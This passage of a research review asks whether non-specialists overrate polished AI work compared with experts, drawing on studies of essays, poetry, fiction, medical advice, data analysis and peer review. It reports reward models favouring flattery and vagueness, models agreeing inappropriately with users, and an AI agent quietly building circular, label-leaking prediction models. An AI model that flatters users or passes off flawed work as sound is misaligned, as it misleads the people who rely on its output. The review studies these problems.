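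In the fourth study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked six pupils' essays and 24 essays by four AI models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' essays 53.44. Two criteria, correct spelling and a suitably formal style, accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap, or 44.7 per cent. The pupils did better on creative content, by 4.44 to 1.39 out of ten, and on natural Korean phrasing, although the three markers agreed poorly about both.

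The AI essays led not only on spelling but on all six criteria for argument and evidence, which together contributed about 9.1 points, slightly more than spelling and style. They were ahead on content, organisation and expression, so changing the balance between the three would not have reversed the result. But none of the criteria covered whether the evidence in an essay was true, so a well-developed argument from an invented fact could have scored full marks. The markers were also not fully blind, because they had learned the sources of an earlier set of essays before drawing up the criteria.

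A direct test of the mechanism would vary polish and soundness separately. Researchers could take sound and unsound reports, produce a plain and a polished version of each, and ask experts and non-specialists to grade them. If the mechanism is right, polish should raise the non-specialists' grades more than the experts', and the effect should be the same whether a person or an AI system did the polishing.

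### How training on approval can favour polish

Language models are polished partly because developers train them on people's preferences. The developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

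1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

so a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

The score predicts approval, which matches correctness only as far as the people choosing can tell what is correct. If they judge like the non-specialist in the example, ten more points of polish will raise a response's mark by seven, compared with three for the same gain in soundness. Training will then mostly add polish, unless soundness is much easier to improve. Developers can reduce the problem in mathematics and programming by testing answers automatically, but there is no such test for a strategy paper.

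Length may make AI responses look better than they are. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper about AI's influence on academic style, reports from earlier research that raters prefer longer responses, that training makes responses longer, and that much of the measured improvement from this kind of training comes from length. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text and emojis. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

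Training can also exaggerate people's tastes or go against them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote AI answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared which versions people and reward models chose. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred answers with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with more of it (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice more than half the time.

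Some habits of AI writing may come from mistakes in the reward model rather than from tuning to impress readers, and a manager may find them as tiresome as anyone else does.

Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer AI responses that agree with them. If they do, a model trained on their choices may learn to endorse a manager's bad plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one in three collections of human choices. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the choices favoured agreement by 23.4 points in one collection and disagreement by 2.3 points in another.

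Giving a model information about the user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Experiments on how people respond to agreement from AI also conflict. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes one study in which participants trusted and preferred models that affirmed what they had done. In another, with 1,500 participants, making a model more agreeable lowered its perceived usefulness. Agreement is more likely to sway a manager who puts questions to the AI herself, because a report that an employee made with AI will reflect the manager's opinions only if the employee included them in the request.

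### Workslop

Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the word "workslop" in September 2025 for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *AI Workslop*, by the philosopher de Fine Licht (2026), defines it similarly, as output that seems adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. In this report's terms, workslop has high polish and low soundness.

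Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States and reported in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* that 41 per cent could recall receiving workslop that affected their own work. In the same survey, 53 per cent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Recipients estimated that each case took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to sort out, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026). The preprint *Workslop* describes a survey of 962 American desk workers, 38 per cent of whom had received workslop and estimated that they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it.

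All these figures are people's opinions and recollections. Nobody examined the documents to see whether they were bad or whether AI had produced them. The surveys' headline figures also include no comparable rate for poor work done without AI, which was common in offices before 2022.

The surveys also leave out the cases that the complaint about managers concerns, because people can report workslop only if they noticed that the work was poor. A manager fooled by a polished report would say that she had received a good one. Some managers did notice, since 18 per cent of respondents said they had received workslop from someone who reported to them, according to Fortune (2025).

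Polish may also mislead people who could find the errors but do not look for them. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also mention that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the federal government. The firm presumably employs people who could have caught the errors, so lack of skill is not the obvious explanation.

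### If evaluators learn, or AI work improves

If managers overrate AI work because they trust polish, they should stop overrating it once they learn that polish is a poor sign of quality. The non-specialist who gave every AI report 78 would give each one 60 after learning that their average soundness was 60. She would no longer overrate AI reports on average, but she still could not tell a good one from a bad one.

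She can make that correction only if she knows which reports came from AI. If she doesn't, and many of her staff use it, polish becomes a less reliable sign of quality in everyone's work, including reports written without AI. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may then rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Managers could similarly put more trust in reports from staff they already rate highly.

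Learning also depends on finding out which reports were wrong, and using AI may not teach people that. Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in which trust rose more among less skilled workers than among more skilled ones after they had used the agents. They suggest that trust may grow fastest where it is least accurate, but note that nobody has tested this. The less skilled workers may simply have had better reason to trust the agents, since in the same evaluation the bottom quarter of workers outperformed the agent in only 27 per cent of comparisons, against 74 per cent for the top quarter.

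Another solution is to make the wording of an answer a better guide to its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations so that they sounded unsure when the model's calculations gave its answer a low probability. People were then better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The problem also shrinks as the content of AI work improves. In the two-report example, the expert too would prefer the AI report once its soundness rose above 62.5. If AI reports averaged 78 for soundness, the non-specialist's marks would be right on average, and if they averaged more than that, she would underrate them. Most of the studies of polish used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, and Kusumegi and colleagues note that their data predate more advanced reasoning models. These older results may overstate the gap between polish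 and soundness in newer AI work.

Better average quality would not make the remaining bad reports easier to spot. If nine AI reports in ten are sound and all ten are equally well written, a manager who cannot check the content will overrate the unsound one.

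## Do lay readers rate AI creative work higher than experts do?

When AI writes fiction from an ordinary prompt, lay readers rate it higher than trained writers do. The gap narrows if the AI has had extra training on the books of the author it is imitating, and the trained writers then prefer the AI version too. It is harder to say whether lay readers overrate AI fiction, because there is no correct answer to check their ratings against.

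### ChatGPT's poems

In November 2024 newspapers widely reported that people preferred ChatGPT's poems to Shakespeare's. The reports were based on *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, a 2024 paper by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They used the first five short poems ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman and Plath. According to the publisher's release on the science news site Scimex, 1,634 people each tried to tell which of ten poems were by AI. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and judged AI poems to be human work more often than they did the real poets' poems.

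Other participants rated the poems without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated the AI poems as high as or higher than the human ones on 13 qualities, from beauty to wit, according to The Decoder's *People prefer AI poetry to Shakespeare when they don't know it's AI*. Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about who wrote the poems, they complained that a poem made no sense more often for human poems than for AI ones, and some took the difficulty as a sign that a machine had written the poem.

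The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all the poems and harshly criticised ChatGPT's in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He points out that nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year at most. He also found that ChatGPT used very few verse forms. Anyone who attributed to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, single couplet and poem in plainly rhymed four-line stanzas would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. Using that rule takes some familiarity with ChatGPT's output but hardly any knowledge of poetry, which may be why participants with more experience of poetry did not guess measurably better.

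The study shows that people who seldom read poetry liked these AI poems, but it included no poets or critics, so it doesn't show whether experts would have liked them less.

### Readers who value different things

Studies that did use literary experts had mostly found the opposite preference. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain the conflict by looking at what individual readers value. They combined five earlier collections of ratings, which covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The readers preferred AI work at very different rates in four of the collections:

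| Human writers | AI system | Readers | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | BART, a small model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Authors of five short stories | 12 language models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.1% |
| Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

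The researchers measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the mood changed. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and trained a program to predict the preferred story from the differences in those features. How heavily the program relied on each feature gave every reader a profile of 17 weights. The researchers then used a computer to sort the profiles into two groups, without including data on which readers were experts.

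The groups largely matched expertise anyway. Most of the lay readers fell into one group, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and the handling of emotion. The literature students split between the two. The stories the experts favoured were less cheerful on average, varied more in mood and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next.

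On this account, the earlier studies got different results because they used different kinds of readers, and readers rate an AI story highly when they value the features it is strong in.

But the collections also used different texts. The business students compared a small model with average writers, while the critics compared larger models with prize-winning writers. The critics might therefore have preferred the human stories even if they had valued the same things as the students. The texts could also have produced the two groups of profiles. If all the stories in a collection have sentences of similar length, sentence length cannot predict anyone's choices, whatever the readers care about. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their division between experts and non-experts depends on the dataset and that their method cannot establish causes. To find out whether expertise matters, researchers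 need experts and non-experts to judge the same texts.

### Experts and lay readers on the same excerpts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how experts and lay readers judged AI writing. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain with no specialist training in literature.

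The experts also wrote the human excerpts. For each of 50 well-known authors, three experts received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage. Each then wrote a version of that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt on the same content.

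Readers saw each pair without labels and chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate task, they saw the pair alongside the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Experts never judged their own writing. Because everyone had to pick one excerpt from each pair, how harshly someone judged could not affect the results as it does when people give marks out of ten.

The paper gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 70 per cent chance means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Here, the odds ratio is the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose a human one. Every pair contains one of each, so if a share *p* of the choices go to AI,

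odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]².

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means readers favour AI. The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 5.42 means AI won 70 per cent of the time, not 84 per cent, as it would without the squaring. The table converts each ratio into the approximate share of choices that went to AI.

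| AI text and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: share for AI | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers: share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer in style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, the experts chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27 per cent of the time, and the lay readers did so about 57 per cent of the time. This is what we would expect if managers overrate AI output because it exceeds their own skills, although the lay readers were online survey participants, not managers.

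Most of that 30-point gap could come from lay readers seeing no difference between the excerpts. Readers who chose at random would pick AI half the time, 23 points more often than the experts did. Only the remaining seven points show that lay readers favoured the AI text.

The style results fit this interpretation. Readers chose which excerpt sounded more like a passage on the same screen, a judgment that depends less on personal taste. Lay readers split almost evenly, while experts usually chose the human version.

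### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on chosen texts. They bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and split the text into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into that author's prose. They excluded the test passages from the training. The median cost was $81 per author.

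The experts now preferred the fine-tuned AI excerpts to those of their fellow writers, choosing them 58 per cent of the time for quality and 74 per cent for style. Lay readers chose them more often, 70 and 80 per cent of the time. Random choice cannot explain this stronger preference, because it would have pulled the lay readers' share down towards 50 per cent. But if expert opinion is the standard, the lay readers were right that the AI text was better and disagreed with the experts only about how often.

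The comparison before and after fine-tuning is somewhat uneven, because the prompted excerpts came from three models imitating 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o, imitating 30. But *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* also reports results for GPT-4o alone. The experts preferred its excerpts to the human writers' 12 per cent of the time when it was prompted and about five times as often after it was fine-tuned.

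Few managers are likely to receive text from a model trained on one novelist's complete works. The results for ordinary prompting are more relevant to the text they do receive, though the experiment's prompts were far more detailed than most people would write.

### Two papers on one experiment

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reports a sharper change. The gap between experts and lay judges on writing quality was 38.7 percentage points with ordinary prompting but only 6.7 points after fine-tuning, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant.

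The two papers don't independently confirm each other, because both describe 28 MFA writers, the same 50 authors, the same models, and 150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned pairs, with three experts judging each pair. They differ mainly in their lay readers. The January paper used 131, with five judging each pair, while the current version of the other paper used 516, with about 20 judging each pair. The 516 may include the 131.

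The papers also count the choices differently. The January paper records only which excerpt most judges preferred in each pair, so one dissenting expert out of three is not counted. Individual experts chose prompted AI text about 27 per cent of the time, but a majority of experts preferred it in only 17.3 per cent of pairs. When every choice is counted separately, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between experts and lay readers from about 30 points to about 12. The remaining gap was statistically significant with the larger lay group.

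### What the experts had noticed

The experts' change of mind suggests they had been reacting to particular habits of AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through AI-detection software, which flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that the software rated as more AI-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of that relationship, and three measured features of style, including cliché density, accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, these features explained almost none of the relationship.

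Clichés are a fault in literary prose, so the experts may have noticed bad writing that lay readers missed. The judges' reasons support this. Lay judges tended to praise excerpts that flowed well or were easy to follow, and one objected to the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often pointed to particular lines. Two experts separately criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

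The experts may also have marked down the AI excerpts because they recognised them as AI writing, whatever their quality, even though nobody had told them which ones they were. In interviews after the experiment, several of the writers said they had thought they could spot AI writing. One said of the choice between a person and a machine, "you want to always be picking the person".

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because fine-tuning removed both the faults in the writing and the signs that AI wrote it. Researchers could test them by adding the same clichés to human excerpts. If experts mark those excerpts down as severely as the AI ones, they are responding to the writing itself.

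Even trained writers sometimes judged excerpts by their polish. One admitted looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier excerpt over the more original one. Another thought people respond well to whatever seems smoother at first glance, especially in short pieces without context.

The excerpts were also too short to test much of what makes fiction good. The researchers supplied the content, so neither the human writers nor the models had to invent a plot or sustain a character over hundreds of pages. A publisher deciding whether to buy a novel has to judge plot and character too, and lay readers might disagree with experts about those more or less than they did about style.

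### Taste or error

The main objection to treating lay readers as mistaken is that they may have different tastes. The University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* quotes a poetry professor there who thought this might explain the poetry result. Marco and colleagues go further and doubt that there is any universal standard of good writing. The economics blog Marginal Revolution accepted that people may have poor taste but did not think this made the result much less important, in a 2024 post with the same title as the poetry paper.

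Davis takes a position between the two. He considers it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is far better than ChatGPT's imitation, because it is richer and makes the reader think more. But he says it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. A reader can enjoy a poem more while accepting that it is the lesser work, just as people enjoy films they would not call great. Asking people which text they prefer can therefore give a different answer from asking which is better.

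Some lay judgements are still mistakes, whatever the reader's taste. A reader who gives a poem a low mark because she mistakenly thinks it is nonsense has misread it. Porter and Machery's explanation implies that this happened often. A researcher could find out how often by explaining the difficult poems to readers and asking them to choose again. Readers who changed their minds would have been wrong by their own standards, and those who still preferred the simple poems would have a different taste.

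Other faults, such as copying, are not matters of taste. Davis found that one of ChatGPT's "Chaucer" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and that a "Dickinson" poem began with a complete stanza by Dickinson. A manager who had asked for original verse would have a serious problem with these poems however much she liked them, and she would need to know some poetry to notice it.

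### How far readers agree

If lay readers share a taste that differs from the experts', they should agree with one another about which excerpts are better. The January paper measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For writing quality, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 among experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 among lay judges. If judges choose AI and human excerpts about equally often, they would agree on about 50 per cent of pairs by chance. Two experts would then agree on roughly 70 to 84 per cent of pairs, and two lay judges on roughly 54 to 61 per cent.

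The lay judges therefore agreed on little beyond a mild overall preference for AI. They may have had definite but differing tastes, or they may have struggled to see any difference and guessed. They may also have put in less effort than the experts. In the larger study, experts received $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while lay readers received about $15 an hour. However, the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations.

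The experts' agreement does not prove that they were right. They had trained in similar programmes, and people with the same training will agree even if it has given them an unusual taste. One expert told the interviewers that MFA students arrive having read the same books, and another compared AI's uniform voice to the uniformity these programmes encourage. However, loyalty to their own kind of writing cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts stopped preferring their colleagues' work once the AI text improved. Their agreement still makes them useful evaluators for anyone who wants a repeatable judgement, such as a literary magazine choosing stories for readers like these experts.

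A manager who buys writing for the general public needs to know what the public will like. If she prefers a prompted AI passage to one by a trained writer, slightly more than half of educated readers would probably agree with her, judging by the 57 per cent figure. An expert who rejected the passage would be applying a standard that most of those readers do not share. On this view, the manager is not overrating the AI text for that purpose, but the expert is underrating it.

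The low agreement among lay readers weakens her case, though. Their slight preference for AI appears only when researchers add up thousands of choices. One lay reader's choice on a particular pair is a poor guide to another's, so a manager with no literary training cannot assume that her customers share her reaction. She would learn more by showing both versions to a few dozen of them. Advertisers can also compare the sales that two versions of an advertisement produce, a measure that doesn't depend on the manager's or the copywriter's taste.

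A preference for AI work in blind tests may also disappear when the work is sold, because people tend to rate creative work lower when they know it came from AI.

### Images and newer models

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus et al., 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 lay people of similar education. Participants wrote prompts for an image generator, either to copy a picture as closely as possible or to produce one as different from it as possible. The artists did slightly better at both tasks, based on a computed measure of image similarity.

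Participants then chose the best of the four images that each prompt had produced. Each choice had a right answer, because a computer could measure which image was closest to the original or furthest from it. The artists, who had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, chose no better than the lay people. This is weak evidence that artists have no advantage in judging, because the four images were usually so alike that even a very good judge would have had few differences to go on. The task also tested how well people met a set goal, not whether they thought the pictures were good.

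*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found that participants liked AI-generated images more than a selection of human-made ones and could not reliably tell them apart. Without experts' ratings of the same images, the result could mean that the participants overrated the AI art, or that it was better than the human art the researchers had selected.

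The models in the writing experiments are now old. Porter and Machery used ChatGPT 3.5, and the prompted excerpts in the MFA experiment came from models released in 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. That is close to the 57 per cent in the MFA experiment, but the readers chose to take the quiz, and the figure does not separate experts from lay readers.

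Experts' strong dislike of prompted AI text may not apply to current models. The dislike disappeared when fine-tuning removed the clichés and other habits that marked the text as AI. If newer models have lost those habits without fine-tuning, experts should now rate their work closer to the way lay readers do. The gap should remain if the models have kept those habits or acquired new ones that experts notice and lay readers do not.

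## Do specialists rate AI analysis lower than non-specialists do?

Unlike fiction, analytic work usually has a right answer or at least recognisable mistakes, so researchers can often check whether a generous mark is wrong or just reflects a difference in taste. When an analysis contains a serious flaw, specialists tend to mark it down further than non-specialists do. But they do not rate AI analysis lower across the board. In some recent blind tests, qualified judges preferred it to work by other people in their profession.

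### Doctors judging advice on X-rays

The clearest comparison comes from medicine. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to judge diagnostic advice about chest X-rays. The non-radiologists often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, much like a manager who knows a kind of work well without having specialised in it.

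Each doctor saw eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong, and the cases with wrong suggestions varied between doctors. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but people had written all of it. The doctors rated the quality of each piece of advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

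| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Points lost when the label said AI | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Got both cases with wrong advice wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Got both cases with wrong advice right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The gap between the radiologists' ratings of good and bad advice was two and a half times as large as the gap in the other doctors' ratings. Gaube and colleagues analysed the groups in separate statistical models, so the table includes no direct test of the difference between them, but the standard errors allow a rough check. Each of the two figures in the first row has a standard error of 0.12, so the difference of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.12² + 0.12²), or 0.17. The difference is three and a half times its standard error, which makes it very unlikely to be due to chance.

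The result for the AI label is much less certain. The groups' reactions to the label differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists did rate advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the study does not establish that they reacted to the label differently from the other doctors.

### Why the errors were generous

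Both the radiologists and the other doctors rated accurate advice highly, but only the radiologists gave inaccurate advice low ratings. The other doctors' mistakes were therefore mostly ratings that were too high, which looks like the upward bias managers are accused of.

However, a doctor with no bias could make the same mistakes. Suppose right advice deserves a 6 and wrong advice a 4, and a doctor who cannot tell them apart knows that three-quarters of the advice is right. Her best option is to give every case a 5.5. Her marks are then correct on average, but she underrates the right advice by half a point and overrates the wrong advice by one and a half. When most of the work is good, an evaluator who cannot tell good from bad will overrate the bad pieces by more than she underrates the good ones.

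The other doctors also overrated wrong advice whichever label it carried, and the AI label did not raise their ratings. The experiment is good evidence about how doctors judge a diagnosis, but because people wrote the advice, it cannot show whether an AI system's fluent prose would have misled the doctors further.

The specialists' advantage over the other doctors was smaller in their diagnoses than in their ratings. Each doctor received two wrong suggestions, so the percentages in the table imply that radiologists got about 50 per cent of those cases wrong and the other doctors about 62 per cent. Every doctor in the experiment received advice, so it cannot rule out that some would have made the same mistakes without it. The radiologists had a lower opinion of AI-labelled advice, but this made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

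### When the advice shows its reasons

A follow-up experiment gave the same patient cases to 222 doctors from the same specialties. This time all the advice was correct, and some of it came with marks on the X-ray showing where the abnormality was.

The marks raised the non-radiologists' ratings of the advice and improved their diagnoses to about the radiologists' level. They made no significant difference to the radiologists, who presumably already knew where to look. A mark on an X-ray is part of how the advice looks, but it also gives a non-specialist something to check, which elegant wording does not. The higher ratings were therefore reasonable. The experiment doesn't show whether a mark in the wrong place would have raised the ratings just as much.

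The radiologists rated this correct advice 0.24 points higher than the other doctors did, so general harshness doesn't explain their lower ratings of wrong advice in the first experiment. This pattern is what you would expect from people who are better at telling correct advice from wrong.

The AI label had no significant effect on either group's ratings in the follow-up. That weakens the case that radiologists are prejudiced against AI advice, at least when the advice is right.

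### A data analysis with a hidden flaw

Doctors in these experiments judged a one-line diagnosis. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examines a longer analysis that an AI system had actually helped to produce. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, all using the same AI agent.

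The task's instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. When the researchers simply passed these instructions to the agent, it used some columns of the data to invent a label for "leavers", then used the same columns to predict that label. Data scientists call this flaw label leakage. The resulting accuracy of 90 per cent or more is meaningless as a measure of how well the model predicts who leaves.

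Fifteen participants handed in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) containing a working model. Eleven of the 15 models were circular. Two experts realised this about their own model, but no novice did. Four of seven experts could explain which features their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Two novices, both designers, produced notebooks with every required part but scored zero for understanding their contents.

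This is close to the situation in the complaint, where a capable professional from another field has a finished-looking analysis and cannot see why it is worthless. The novices' notebooks were also 14.6 per cent more complete on average than the experts', so anyone judging by whether all the sections were there would have preferred the novices' work, even though the experts' scored somewhat higher for validity (59 per cent against 50). With so few people, the difference in validity could be chance.

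Experts did not always check the work well. Three of the eight also scored zero for understanding. One of them gave the work to several AI agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reading the result. Ma and colleagues also used a language model to suggest grades for the notebooks, and it sometimes missed the leakage that the human graders then found.

The study gives less support to the idea that unskilled people are the most impressed by AI. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI finished more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), although the graders did not score their notebooks higher. But trust was more common among the experts (seven of eight, by the researchers' cut-offs) than among the novices (seven of 12).

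Part of that pattern comes from how the researchers measured expertise. Participants reported their own expertise, and a quarter of the questions asked how often they did data-science work with AI. Someone who uses AI constantly would score higher on expertise and probably on trust. Participants were also judging work they had produced with the agent's help, so their confidence may not predict well how they would judge a colleague's notebook.

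### Specialists and non-specialists on the same AI plans

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, the lung-cancer study in which the two experts barely agreed, also collected marks from non-specialists. Four reviewers who knew biomedicine, but not this kind of genetic analysis, marked the same 21 AI-written plans as the experts. The study had no human-written plans, so it could not measure whether reviewers favour AI, but it could have shown whether non-specialists give higher marks than experts.

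The experts gave the plans higher marks than the non-specialists did. Plans by ordinary AI systems averaged 5.11 out of seven from the experts and 4.47 from the non-specialists, and plans by systems with added "skills" averaged 5.50 and 4.72. But these marks are not directly comparable, because the experts gave a single mark for overall quality, while the non-specialists' figure is an average of five marks for qualities such as clarity and practical usefulness. It is unclear how much of the gap would have remained if both groups had answered the same question.

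One result looks like the effect of polish. Adding the skills to Kimi K2.6 raised the non-specialists' marks by 1.68 points but left the experts' mark for overall quality unchanged. The researchers suggest that the skills made the plans more readable and better organised but didn't fix the faults that experts cared about. However, the comparison covers only three plans. With GPT-5.4, the skills raised the experts' marks by 1.25 points and the non-specialists' by only 0.23, the opposite of what we would expect from polish. The researchers also work for the company whose skills they were testing, though neither group of reviewers knew which plans had been made with them.

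### Academics who preferred AI theories

Specialists do not always rate AI analysis below good human work. In a study by Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, two senior academics preferred AI analysis to good human work in a blind test. The 25 AI models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students in the study were asked to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others do not. They could draw on factors such as the estimated share of women among a paper's authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal.

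One of the two academics specialised in race and gender inequality and the other in how people work with AI. They rated a random selection of the theories without knowing who or what had written each one. They gave the AI theories higher marks than theories by doctoral students, senior researchers or people who had published on the subject.

These ratings can be compared with later results because everyone also had to predict which factors would matter in a large collection of papers, and in which direction. Li and colleagues scored the predictions from −1 for exactly the wrong pattern to 1 for a perfect match.

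| What they predicted | AI models | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Race: single factors | 0.416 | 0.411 |
| Gender: single factors | 0.624 | 0.578 |
| Race: pairs of factors | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| Gender: pairs of factors | −0.013 | −0.005 |

The AI models did significantly better on two of the four tasks and about equally well on the others. By this standard, an academic who preferred the AI theories was mostly choosing the better forecaster.

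The academics may still have favored the AI theories more than they deserved. The AI explanations were 270 to 300 words long, compared with 120 to 130 for the human ones, and their diagrams had about seven causal links, compared with five. Theories with more links received higher ratings but did not predict the data any better. Those ratings came from an AI evaluator, which rated every theory, but they correlated closely with the academics' ratings on the theories both had rated (0.82). Length and elaboration probably impressed the specialists as they impress other people, but they do not explain the whole preference, since AI theories still received higher ratings than human ones of average complexity.

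Marking theories one at a time also hides a weakness in the AI models' theories, which were very alike. When Li and colleagues pooled each group's predictions about single factors and race, the humans scored 0.584 and the AI models 0.475, because the humans' mistakes differed and partly cancelled out. A manager who compares one AI proposal with one human proposal could correctly prefer the AI's every time and still end up with a poorer set of ideas.

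The human theorists may not have done their best work for an unpaid survey, though they typically spent more than two hours on it. The task's fixed list of factors and set format may also have suited AI.

### Editors comparing peer reviews

Judges preferred AI work by a wider margin in a Harvard study of peer reviews, the reports in which researchers criticise one another's papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 134 reviews from a service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers. The papers' authors had rated most of these reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the 124 papers they covered.

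Three former editors of major journals each read ten pairs of reviews and chose the better review in each pair. They picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the editors did not know one review in each pair came from AI, so a label cannot explain the result.

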